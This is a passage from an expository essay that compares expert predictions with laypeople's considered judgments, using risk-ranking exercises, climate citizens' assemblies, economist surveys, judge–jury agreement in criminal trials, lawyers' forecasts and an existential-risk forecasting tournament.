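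### Ranking risks from the same information

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that its budget and staffing followed public perceptions of risk more closely than its own staff's ranking of the risks, as Hammitt recounts in *Comparative Risk Analysis*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later developed a standard procedure in which people study risks before ranking them. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes it. The organizers define a set of hazards, choose attributes that apply to all of them, such as deaths per year and the delay between exposure and illness, and write a summary sheet of a few pages on each hazard. Participants study the sheets and rank the hazards in two ways. In the holistic version, they put the hazards in order of concern. In the multiattribute version, they state how much each attribute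 matters to them, and the organizers work out a ranking from their answers.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers have mostly tested whether the procedure gives consistent results. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested it on 218 professional risk managers, who ranked health and safety hazards at a fictitious middle school. The holistic and multiattribute rankings were reasonably consistent, and different individuals and groups ranked the hazards similarly. In *Ecological Risk Ranking*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004) extended the method to environmental hazards and had 23 laypeople rank ten of them in an imaginary Midwestern county. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) reports that five lay groups of eight or nine people in China agreed with each other more as the exercise went on. *Examining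 the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) finds that the procedure produced better-informed rankings, with less evidence of bias, than a national survey on homeland security risks.

These results suggest that the rankings laypeople reach after deliberating are more than noise. They don't show that laypeople agree with risk managers, since two groups can each be consistent and still disagree with each other.

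*Risk Ranking* (Webster, Jardine and colleagues, 2008) directly compared laypeople with experts, using a modified version of the method. At the University of Alberta in Canada, 29 members of the public and 21 experts from universities, ministries and regulators read the same sheets on six food risks. Each person then ranked the risks from 1 (highest) to 6 (lowest) before any discussion. The averages below are calculated from the percentages the paper reports.

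| Risk | Average rank, public | Average rank, experts |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* O157:H7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Salmonella | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Acrylamide | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Botulism | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| BSE (mad cow disease) | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Paralytic shellfish poisoning | 4.9 | 4.2 |

On average, laypeople and experts ranked the same two bacteria highest. The two groups differed significantly on every risk except *E. coli*, although only the difference on acrylamide would remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. Acrylamide is a chemical that forms when people fry or bake starchy foods. Ten of the 29 laypeople ranked it first, while 18 of the 21 experts ranked it last or second to last.

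In the discussions afterward, many laypeople said they had ranked acrylamide high because scientists knew so little about it. The experts were more inclined to wait and see whether it became a problem. Both groups had read the same sheet, so they seem to have disagreed about how to treat an uncertain danger, which more reading wouldn't necessarily resolve.

### Climate assemblies and national plans

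Citizens' assemblies give laypeople far more time. In *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation*, Lage, Thema and colleagues (2023) counted how many climate recommendations from assemblies in ten European countries and one for the European Union involved "sufficiency", which means reducing consumption and production by changing social practices instead of relying on cleaner technology alone. For example, 78% of Scotland's assembly supported a tax on frequent flyers, and 93% of Spain's supported a four-day week to reduce commuting.

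Of the assemblies' 860 recommendations to limit climate change, 332 (39%) involved sufficiency. Eight of the countries also had a National Energy and Climate Plan, the road map to 2030 that each EU member state submits. In those eight, 240 of the assemblies' 596 recommendations (40%) involved sufficiency, compared with 66 of the plans' 812 measures (8%). Regulation also made up a larger share of the instruments the assemblies proposed for sufficiency (34%) than of those in the plans (11%).

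The national plans are government documents, so this may not be a gap between citizens and experts. Officials write the plans to an EU template with sections on renewable energy and efficiency but none on reducing demand. Lage and colleagues suggest that governments also worry about re-election, economic growth and industries that would lose sales, while assembly members don't have to carry out their proposals and may overlook side effects.

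Experts also brief the assemblies, and Lage and colleagues cite a growing body of work by scientists who consider sufficiency unavoidable. The assemblies may therefore have agreed with the scientists who advised them more than their governments did. Nobody can calculate g, because those scientists' own answers and the members' opinions before deliberation are missing.

The high support reported for the assemblies' proposals should also be interpreted with care. Lage and colleagues put average approval of the sufficiency policies at 93% after excluding proposals that fewer than half of an assembly's members supported. They also counted approval in Austria and Luxembourg, whose assemblies worked by consensus, as 100% or close to it. The share of sufficiency policies ranged from 13% in Denmark to 63% in Luxembourg, so assemblies studying the same problem can reach different conclusions.

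### Economists and the public

Economics has better measurements of expert opinion, but not of lay deliberation. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared a panel of 41 prominent economists with surveys of about 1,000 American households each. On 19 policy questions, the share of economists who agreed with a statement differed from the share of households by an average of 35 percentage points. The gap was 5 points on whether school vouchers would benefit most students and 70 points on whether a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel standards for cars.

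Politics explains little of this gap. The economists trusted markets more than the public did and leaned further left, but when Sapienza and Zingales restricted the public sample to Democrats who trusted markets at least moderately, the average gap fell only to 30 points.

They then tested whether learning what economists thought would change people's answers. For three questions, they repeated the survey with a new sample and added a sentence saying that nearly all economic experts agreed with the statement. Their figures are enough to calculate g.

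| Statement | Public, not told | Public, told | Economists | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to reduce emissions than car standards | 23% | 26% | 93% | 0.04 |
| NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, made Americans better off on average | 46% | 51% | 95% | 0.10 |
| It is hard to predict stock prices | 55% | 42% | 100% | −0.29 |

None of these is close to 1/2, and the expert verdict predicts lay opinion better than the initial poll does only above that level. Weighting each question by the square of its initial distance gives an average of about −0.01. The 3-point rise on the carbon tax is within the sampling error for two surveys of this size, but the 13-point fall on stock prices is not. The public did not deliberate, since it was given only one sentence about the consensus and never heard the economists' reasons. Its opinion might have moved further if it had.

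Informed-opinion imputation, which statistically estimates what a public would think if everyone scored highly on a quiz, suggests larger changes. In his essay *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that such estimates generally show an American public that is more socially liberal and more economically conservative. That would bring the public closer to economists on free trade, but not on every issue. The economists in Sapienza and Zingales's study overwhelmingly believed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, and most of the public did not.

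Caplan's example quiz questions also don't test the knowledge that might bring laypeople closer to economists' views. A person could know how many senators each state has and who sits on the Supreme Court without knowing why economists favor a carbon tax. Opinions can also still lead people to acquire knowledge, rather than the reverse. Caplan thinks this matters less in politics than in consumer choices, since few people study international trade for fun, but people who already like markets may be more likely to study economics.

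Sapienza and Zingales doubt that ignorance is the main problem. Most people knew that fuel standards had a cost, since 70% of the public expected them to raise car prices. Among those who preferred standards to a gasoline tax, only 17% changed their minds when asked to suppose that the government promised to offset the tax by lowering their other taxes. Of those who didn't change their minds, 51% said they didn't trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they didn't trust experts.

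Economists and the public may also have been answering different questions. Ninety-two percent of economists agreed that the stimulus had reduced unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, the figures were 46% and 43%. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists read the first statement literally, so that a single extra job would make it true, while ordinary people took both statements to ask whether the stimulus was worthwhile. If so, expert judgments can fail to predict the public's considered judgment because the experts have answered a narrower question.

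### Do people follow a panel of citizens more than experts?

Someone who doesn't trust experts may still trust ordinary people who have studied a subject. Sloman, Kupor and Yokum (2021), in *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?*, tested this in five online experiments with 1,359 participants. They use "consensus conference" to mean a panel of citizens that deliberates for three days, much as in a Deliberative Poll. The online participants spent three or four minutes reading about policies. Some also learned how such a panel's opinion had changed, and in the last three experiments others learned what experts thought.

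One of the policies was "baby bonds", a proposal to give every newborn a government-funded savings account. Support on the citizens' panel had fallen from 43% to 13%, and participants in the expert condition read that 13% of financial experts supported it. Because the two figures were the same, the influence of the panel and the experts is easy to compare. In the third experiment, 64% of participants who saw neither figure endorsed the proposal, compared with 40% of those who heard about the panel and 60% of those who heard about the experts. The value of g, calculated separately for each source, was 0.47 for the panel and 0.08 for the experts. In the fourth experiment, the values were 0.47 and 0.18.

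The panel also had significantly more influence than the experts across all the policies in those two experiments, but baby bonds and the minimum wage accounted for most of the difference. The fifth experiment covered eight issues and found no significant difference in influence. The earlier comparison wasn't quite fair to the experts, because readers learned in detail how carefully the panel had studied the issues. Since Sloman and colleagues had invented the expert poll results, the experiments can't show whether the real panel reached conclusions close to those of real experts.

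### Facts, weights and trust

Experts and laypeople can disagree about the facts or about how much each fact should count. Information can settle disagreements about the facts but not necessarily about how to weigh them, which might explain why informed laypeople only sometimes reach the experts' view.

Suppose that people score a hazard by combining the deaths it causes with the dread it inspires, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

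score = w × deaths + (1 − w) × dread

Experts give deaths a weight (w) of 0.9, and laypeople give them 0.5. A chemical causes few deaths (2) but a lot of dread (8), and laypeople initially overestimate the deaths at 6. They therefore score the chemical at 7, while experts score it at 2.6. After learning the true figure, laypeople lower their score to 5. They no longer have any facts wrong, yet g is only (5 − 7)/(2.6 − 7), or 0.45, and the initial poll would have predicted their conclusion better than the expert verdict did. If the experts had also used a weight of 0.5, they would have scored the chemical at 5, and g would have been 1.

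There is good evidence that the weights differ. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) summarizes a 1985 study by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, in which three lay groups and a group of risk-assessment experts judged 30 hazards. How dreadful and how unknown a hazard seemed explained 50% to 61% of the variation in lay judgments of risk, but only about 4% of the variation in the experts' judgments, which followed expected deaths more closely. Hammitt found the same emphasis on expected deaths when he asked 56 professionals and students at a conference on risk to sort 24 risks into three equal categories of importance. Among them, 62% put car accidents in the top category and only 4% put airline accidents there.

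Laypeople can also set different priorities without being ignorant of the death tolls. Friedman (2014) surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks and found a correlation of 0.82 between the perceived and actual numbers of deaths. But these perceptions explained relatively little of what people wanted the government to do. Friedman attributes their priorities mainly to judgments about which victims deserve more protection and where the government should intervene.

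The people in these surveys hadn't deliberated, but several studies of informed laypeople fit the same explanation. In Webster and colleagues' experiment, the public agreed with the experts about *E. coli*, a well-understood infection, but disagreed about acrylamide, where the question was how much weight to give to what wasn't known. Kenyon and Edwards-Jones's respondents may have lacked only facts about the sites. Siegrist and colleagues found that trust was an important predictor of lay rankings, which may help explain why detailed descriptions changed them so little.

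Siegrist and colleagues also suggest that their result arises because laypeople rely more on mental shortcuts, while experts consider how severe and how likely the harm is. If someone ranks pesticides high because the word sounds alarming, longer reflection might bring them around to the experts' view, but it might not if they object to other people imposing the risk on them without their consent. Both reasons would produce the same ranking, so researchers would have to ask participants why they chose it.

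Differences in values don't fully explain when laypeople and experts disagree. Soane (2017) reports that 2,065 people differed from experts when they judged 12 environmental risks one at a time, but ranked the risks much as the experts had when they compared all 12 together. The new format didn't change their values, so at least part of the original disagreement must have had another cause. Morgan and colleagues' risk managers produced similar rankings even though they didn't always agree on how important each attribute was. That can happen when one hazard is worse than another in nearly every respect, because almost any set of weights then gives the same order. Different weights therefore lead to different conclusions mainly when each hazard is worse in some respects and better in others.

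The economic surveys fit even less well with the idea that factual disputes are easier to settle. On the stimulus, the public and the economists were 46 points apart on the factual statement about unemployment, but only 9 points apart on whether the benefits would exceed the costs. On the rescue of American carmakers, the gaps were 30 and 6 points. In general, the gap tended to be widest where the economists agreed most with each other. Some of the apparent agreement on costs and benefits is superficial, because a third of the economists were uncertain or had no opinion about the stimulus, compared with 12% of the public. The surveys also recorded only people's first answers, which might have changed after study.

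Distrust of the government explains some of the factual disagreement. Americans who trusted the government more were more likely to accept that a carbon tax was cheaper. Trust made no significant difference among economists, who seem to have assumed that the government would return the revenue. But distrust can't explain the answers on stock prices, which had no detectable relation to it. The economists were unanimous on that factual question, and people who heard their view were less likely to agree with it.

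## Do judges and lawyers anticipate jury verdicts?

Jury trials avoid two weaknesses of the studies on risk and economics, in which laypeople and experts often had different information or understood the question differently. In an American criminal trial, the judge and the jurors hear the same witnesses and apply the same standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The jurors then deliberate in private and reach a verdict with real consequences. If the judge also records the verdict he or she would have given without a jury, researchers can compare an expert judgment with a considered lay judgment.

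The comparison still has flaws. The judge's verdict is hypothetical, so the judge may give it less thought. Judges sometimes know facts that jurors don't, and jurors may guess the judge's opinion from his or her manner. Plea bargains remove many cases before trial, so the ones that reach a jury aren't typical. Nobody polls the jurors before they hear the evidence, so there is no initial lay judgment from which to calculate the movement ratio. The simplest alternative benchmark is a rule that always predicts conviction, the most common verdict.

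### How often judges and juries agree

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel made the first large comparison in *The American Jury* (1966). It covered 3,576 criminal trials held in 1954, 1955 and 1958 before 555 judges in 47 states and the District of Columbia. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) reproduces the main result, shown here as percentages of all trials.

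| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge would acquit | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Judge would convict | 19 | 64 | 83 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

In 5.5% of the trials the jury was "hung", meaning it couldn't agree on a verdict. Kalven and Zeisel counted half of these as convictions and half as acquittals. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) reports that they chose this split because an experienced prosecutor estimated that about half of hung cases eventually ended in conviction. The choice makes little difference to the agreement rate, which is 78% in the table, about 80% if hung juries are left out, and 75% if every hung jury counts as a disagreement.

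Judges agreed with juries in 78% of trials, but always predicting conviction would have matched the jury in 67%. Knowing the judge's verdict therefore reduces the errors from 33 per 100 trials to 22. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high here because judges and juries both usually convict. Judges would have convicted in 83% of trials, and juries convicted in 67%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would convict in 0.83 × 0.67, or 55.6%, of trials and both would acquit in 0.17 × 0.33, or 5.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 61.2%, and kappa is (0.78 − 0.612)/(1 − 0.612), or 0.43.

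Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with 318 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., using data the National Center for State Courts had collected for a study of hung juries. Judges and juries agreed in 75% of the trials, while always predicting conviction would have been right in 68%. Kappa works out to 0.36. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) leaves out the hung juries and reports slightly higher kappas, 0.47 for the 1950s and 0.38 for the replication.

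Agreement ranged from 89% in Phoenix and 88% in Los Angeles to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. But juries also convicted more often in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so the benchmark was higher there. The judge's verdict beat the benchmark by about 10 points in Phoenix and by only 3 in the Bronx. These four places can't represent the whole country, since the researchers chose two of them because of concerns about their hung juries.

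Findings on civil trials, in which one party sues another, are broadly similar. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (Greene, 2021) concludes from the research that most judges agree with most jury verdicts, even though the evidence can be technical and some jurors struggle with the law.

### Which way they disagree, and when

Judges and juries would sometimes disagree even if they had identical standards, because both make mistakes. Spencer shows how much disagreement this could produce. If a judge and a jury each reached the correct verdict 87% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would agree in 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%, of trials. That is the rate in the four-city data without hung juries. (Spencer treats 87% as a likely upper limit on the juries' accuracy, because a judge and jury who hear the same misleading witness may make the same mistake.)

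However, if judges and juries made each kind of mistake equally often, neither would be consistently more lenient. In the 1950s data, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted in 19% of trials, and the reverse happened in 3%. The replication found 19% and 6%. Chance can't plausibly explain either gap. But juries weren't more lenient in Phoenix, where they convicted against the judge's view in six trials and acquitted against it in three, though that difference is too small to mean much. Farrell and Givelber also note that when judges and juries disagree in civil trials, neither tends to be more lenient.

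The judges in the four-city study also rated the evidence against the defendant from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest). The figures below are calculated from Eisenberg and colleagues' counts.

| Evidence, as the judge rated it | Trials | Judge's verdict matches the jury's | "Always convict" matches the jury's | Only the judge would convict | Only the jury convicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (1–2) | 26 | 81% | 46% | 0 | 5 |
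| Medium (3–5) | 149 | 70% | 61% | 35 | 10 |
| Strong (6–7) | 113 | 86% | 87% | 15 | 1 |

About two-thirds of the disagreements came from cases of medium strength, which made up only half of the trials. Agreement was highest when the evidence was strong, but that rate is the least informative. Judges would have convicted in all but one of those 113 trials, so their verdicts were no guide to which 15 defendants the jury would acquit. Kappa for these trials is about zero.

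When judges thought the evidence was weak, they were more lenient than the jury. This may be partly because the comparison used the judge's own rating, and a judge who finds the evidence weak will naturally want to acquit. When Eisenberg and colleagues used the jurors' ratings instead, juries acquitted more often than judges in weak cases. With medium evidence, juries were more lenient under either set of ratings.

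Knowing that juries are lenient helps more in predicting how many defendants they will convict than in predicting any one verdict. In the 1950s data, judges would have convicted in 83 of every 100 trials, 16 more than juries did. Subtracting 16 would have corrected a forecast of the total based on the judges' verdicts. But juries convicted in 64 of those 83 trials, or 77%, so conviction was still the best guess in each of them, and a general correction for leniency wouldn't have improved that guess.

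### Why they disagree

There is little sign that juries disagree with judges more in complicated cases, as we would expect if jurors often misunderstood the evidence. Eisenberg and colleagues found agreement in 76% of trials where the judge considered the evidence simple and 81% where the judge considered it moderately complex. The rate was only 54% for the most complex evidence, but there were just 13 such trials. In *Trial Complexity*, Heuer and Penrod (1994) studied 75 civil and 85 criminal trials and also found no significant relationship between complexity and agreement.

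Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges why the jury had decided differently. Based on the answers, they attributed 54% of the disagreements to different assessments of the evidence and 40% to jurors' feelings about the law or the defendant. The remaining 6% came from facts only the judge knew or from a mismatch in the lawyers' skill. They thought the first two causes often combined, because close evidence left doubt that "liberated" jurors to follow their sympathies.

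This liberation hypothesis is based on what judges believed about jurors. Farrell and Givelber tested it using jurors' own reports from 289 of the four-city trials. Jurors had rated how fair they found the law and the legally correct outcome, how sorry they felt for the defendant and how much they worried about the consequences of a conviction. If the hypothesis were right, these views should have mattered most when jurors thought the case was close. But in those cases, they didn't predict whether the jury would acquit a defendant the judge would have convicted. Doubts about the law's fairness did predict such acquittals when the judge thought the case was close. Sympathy for the defendant was, if anything, associated with conviction, perhaps because jurors felt sorry for people they had just convicted.

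The most consistent predictor was whether the defendant had a criminal record. When the judge would have convicted, juries acquitted about 41% of defendants without a record and 16% of those with one. Farrell and Givelber conclude that jurors acquit because they evaluate the evidence differently than judges do, rather than out of sentiment. They acknowledge that their data can't fully establish this, because jurors answered after the verdict and may not have recognized how sympathy affected their reading of the evidence.

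Eisenberg and colleagues favor a different explanation, that juries require stronger proof. When judges rated the evidence 4, the midpoint of the scale, they would have convicted about 65% of the time and juries did so about 50% of the time. A higher standard of proof can reflect a difference in values even when a judge and jury agree about the facts. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is c times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and that p is the probability of guilt. Conviction has an expected cost of c × (1 − p) and acquittal has an expected cost of p, so conviction is the better choice only when

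p > c / (c + 1)

If c is 4, the threshold is 80%, and if c is 10, it is about 91%. A judge whose c is 4 and a jury whose c is 10 would disagree about any defendant they both considered 85% likely to be guilty.

But judges' and jurors' stated thresholds don't fit this explanation. Eisenberg and colleagues cite an older survey that asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. Judges averaged 89% and jurors 79%, which should have made the jurors quicker to convict. Perhaps the jurors couldn't translate their standard into a number, or perhaps jurors require no more certainty than judges but find the same evidence less convincing. The trial data can't show which is true, because ratings on a seven-point scale aren't probabilities of guilt.

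### Judges' forecasts of the jury

All of these figures treat the judge's own verdict as a forecast of the jury's, but a judge who would convict may know that the jury won't. The four-city researchers also asked judges to predict the jury's decision, and Farrell and Givelber report the results in a footnote. The table shows these results beside the judges' own verdicts, leaving out hung juries.

| | Judge's own verdict | Judge's forecast |
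|---|---|---|
| Trials | 289 | 264 |
| Matches the jury's verdict | 77% | 81% |
| "Always convict" matches the jury's verdict | 70% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Convictions according to the judge | 234 | 187 |
| Actual convictions | 203 | 185 |

The judges' forecasts beat the always-convict rule by 11 points, while their own verdicts beat it by about 7. The 4-point difference is modest, and the sets of trials aren't identical. Still, against this benchmark the forecasts look better than Farrell and Givelber suggest, who take the 81% as a sign that judges may not be very good at predicting juries. More strikingly, the forecasts show almost no bias. Judges wrongly predicted 26 convictions and 24 acquittals, whereas their own verdicts were harsher than the jury's in 49 trials and more lenient in 18. They evidently knew roughly how much more lenient juries were than they were themselves.

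This is the clearest evidence so far that experts can predict laypeople's considered judgments without sharing them, so researchers have good reason to ask experts for those predictions directly.

It also matters whether judges give their verdicts before or after learning the jury's. In the four-city study, judges recorded their verdicts before. In South Korea, the jury's verdict is advisory, and judges see it before they rule. Korean judges and juries agree more often than American ones, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the judges would have reached the same verdict independently. Suppose a judge would agree with the jury in 78% of trials without knowing its verdict, and defers to the jury in half of the others. Agreement would rise to 89%, although the judge would be no better at anticipating the jury. Researchers who want to test expert judgment as a substitute for lay judgment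 therefore need to record the expert's answer before the expert learns the jury's.

### Lawyers' forecasts

Lawyers have a strong practical reason to predict outcomes, since their clients must decide whether to settle. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked lawyers across the United States to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 cases.

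On average, the lawyers put their chances at 64% and achieved their goals in 57% of cases, but their individual estimates were much too extreme. Those who gave themselves a chance of 45% or less estimated 27% on average but succeeded 48% of the time. Estimates between 46% and 65% were about right. Lawyers who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. The most confident lawyers won more often than the least confident, so the estimates had some predictive value. But the success rate rose by little more than one percentage point for every three points of extra confidence, so the forecasts would have been more accurate if they had been moved a long way toward the average success rate.

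Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were as overconfident as those with less. Asking some lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving an estimate didn't reduce their overconfidence either. Lawyers may have trouble learning from experience because they misremember their predictions. When the cases were over, 66% said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57% had achieved the goal they originally stated. Two-thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the result.

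Lawyers may also overestimate their chances because they are on one side of the case. Civil plaintiffs' lawyers were the most overconfident. On average, they estimated a 65% chance of success but succeeded 52% of the time. Civil defendants' lawyers also estimated 65% but succeeded 63% of the time. Spamann (2024) explains that we can't tell from real cases whether taking a side causes the bias, because lawyers choose which side to work for, and those who already tend to believe plaintiffs may become plaintiffs' lawyers. But in experiments Spamann describes, students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute still tended to overestimate the strength of their case. So it is risky to rely on forecasts from experts who have a stake in the answer.

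However, these lawyers were predicting how their cases would end, and only 31% of the cases went to trial. Another 59% settled, and the rest ended in a dismissal or another procedure. A lawyer can miss the goal because the client accepts a smaller settlement, regardless of what a jury would have decided. The judges had an easier task, since they had seen the whole trial and had no client.

Jacobson, Dobbs-Marsh and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts*, tested forecasts of juries more directly by asking pairs of law students and pairs of experienced trial lawyers to estimate the verdicts of actual juries. Both groups became more accurate after seeing a partner's estimate, but they gave it too little weight, and the lawyers gave it less than the students did. Requiring partners to agree on a joint estimate improved accuracy, and most of the benefit remained when they returned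 to individual estimates.

Jacobson and colleagues also averaged estimates within randomly chosen groups of different sizes. Larger groups were more accurate, and adding a second person brought the largest gain, although averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. To predict what a jury would decide, it is therefore better to average the estimates of at least two lawyers than to let one lawyer decide how much weight to give the other's estimate.

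### How much does the discussion add?

Judges may predict jury verdicts reasonably well because jurors have mostly made up their minds before they deliberate. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, examined questionnaires from jurors in 367 of the four-city trials. Juries convicted 89% of the time when a large majority, such as 8 of 12 jurors, voted to convict on the first ballot, and acquitted 87% of the time when a large majority first voted to acquit. Those rates are higher than the accuracy of the judges' forecasts across all the trials, but they exclude closely divided juries, which are harder to predict.

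Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation only reveals a result that jurors' initial preferences have already determined, but individual jurors' reports suggest that it does more. Waters and Hans found that 24% of jurors changed their minds during deliberation, and 20% said they had not begun to lean toward either side until then. These changes may not have affected the verdicts, since they could cancel out or bring a minority into line with a majority that would have prevailed anyway. Jurors also reported their first votes from memory after the trial, and a first ballot can come after some discussion, so the results don't show what jurors would have decided without talking to each other.

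Jurors can also join a unanimous verdict without being persuaded by it. Waters and Hans asked jurors what they would have decided as a "one-person jury". By their most conservative measure, 38% of juries included someone who would have reached a different verdict from the group's. Jurors' private answers after deliberation are therefore more informative about considered lay judgment than the verdict alone, since the court record doesn't show whether any of them privately disagreed.

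Discussion has a larger effect when a jury must choose an amount of money. In experiments by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman, mock juries typically awarded more in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, than their middle member had favored before deliberating. Groups in Deliberative Polls, by contrast, showed little tendency to move further toward the side they already favored. One likely reason is that participants in those polls answer privately on a fixed scale, while a jury has to agree on a single figure with no obvious upper limit. A lawyer who knew exactly how much each juror wanted to award before deliberation could still underestimate the jury's award.

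## Can experts forecast what other people will conclude after long argument?

When judges forecast a jury's verdict, they have heard the same evidence as the jurors and know that a decision is coming soon. Forecasting what people would think about AI after months of study is harder, because the process is longer and has no fixed end. Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence on this, since they show how much long argument changes well-informed people's minds and how well those people predict each other's answers.

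### Who superforecasters are

In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to future events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

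IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a large program of this kind in 2011, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who recruited thousands of online volunteers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the project named the top 2% of volunteers each year "superforecasters" and put them on teams together the next year.

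On most subjects superforecasters are laypeople, but not typical ones. Among the project's volunteers, 57% had postgraduate training and 83% were men, and the superforecasters had outperformed nearly all the others. They are a useful extreme case because, if hearing the experts' arguments is enough to persuade laypeople, it should persuade those with a record of weighing evidence well.

### Four months of argument about extinction

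The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally. They estimated the chance that various dangers would kill at least a tenth of humanity (a "catastrophe") or nearly everyone ("extinction"), and answered dozens of questions about nearer-term events.

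The tournament had four stages. Participants began with forecasts of their own and then compared arguments in teams, and the experts and superforecasters debated each other only later on. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments for high and low forecasts. The organizers paid for accuracy and also for explanations that persuaded others. These were the final medians, with AI specialists supplying the expert figure in the last row:

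| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that neither side materially moved the other, so the movement ratio (g) was close to zero in both directions. The correct forecast at the outset was that each group would finish roughly where it started. Expecting the superforecasters to come around to the experts' view would have produced an error of about a factor of eight on AI.

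Karger and Rosenberg's team suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Fatigue may also have played a part. Some participants recalled that the two groups had already been working for months when they met, and that they were not required to post in the discussions after that.

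The experts were also not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement work on preventing extinction. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect which experts signed up.

Different expectations about the pace of AI research explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and that of the 20 or so AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from the table's because only some participants took the survey. With the assumption, the experts' median fell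 from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

Laypeople would have made a poor benchmark on these questions. The institute also surveyed the general public, and the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. An initial poll can forecast considered opinion only if people have an opinion that does not change with the wording.

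### Eleven worried people and eleven skeptics

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, a single topic and more structure. It asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical to work out why they disagreed, a format known as adversarial collaboration. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

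After weeks of discussion, neither group had changed its views substantially. The participants also searched for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of 20. So the disagreement didn't come mainly from different expectations about the next few years. It was also unlikely to come from ignorance of the other group's arguments, since the participants had spent weeks on them.

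The two groups were much closer on longer-term risks. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including large falls in population or well-being, the worried group gave a median estimate of 40% and the skeptics 30%. Much of the dispute was about how soon AI could do severe damage, which reflected different outlooks on how quickly the world usually changes. Such outlooks are hard to change through argument because people interpret new evidence according to the outlook they started with.

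### What the early results settle

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants' accuracy on these questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

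The overall record therefore gave neither the experts nor the superforecasters a reason to defer to the other group about 2100, and both could reasonably keep their views. If the experts' record had been clearly better, the superforecasters' refusal to change their views would look stubborn, and the experts' verdict would be a plausible guide to what the superforecasters should have concluded.

However, the experts underestimated AI progress less than the superforecasters did, though both groups were far off. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. That is some reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress, but the evidence comes from only a few closely related questions, and forecasting the speed well doesn't show that someone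 is right about the danger.
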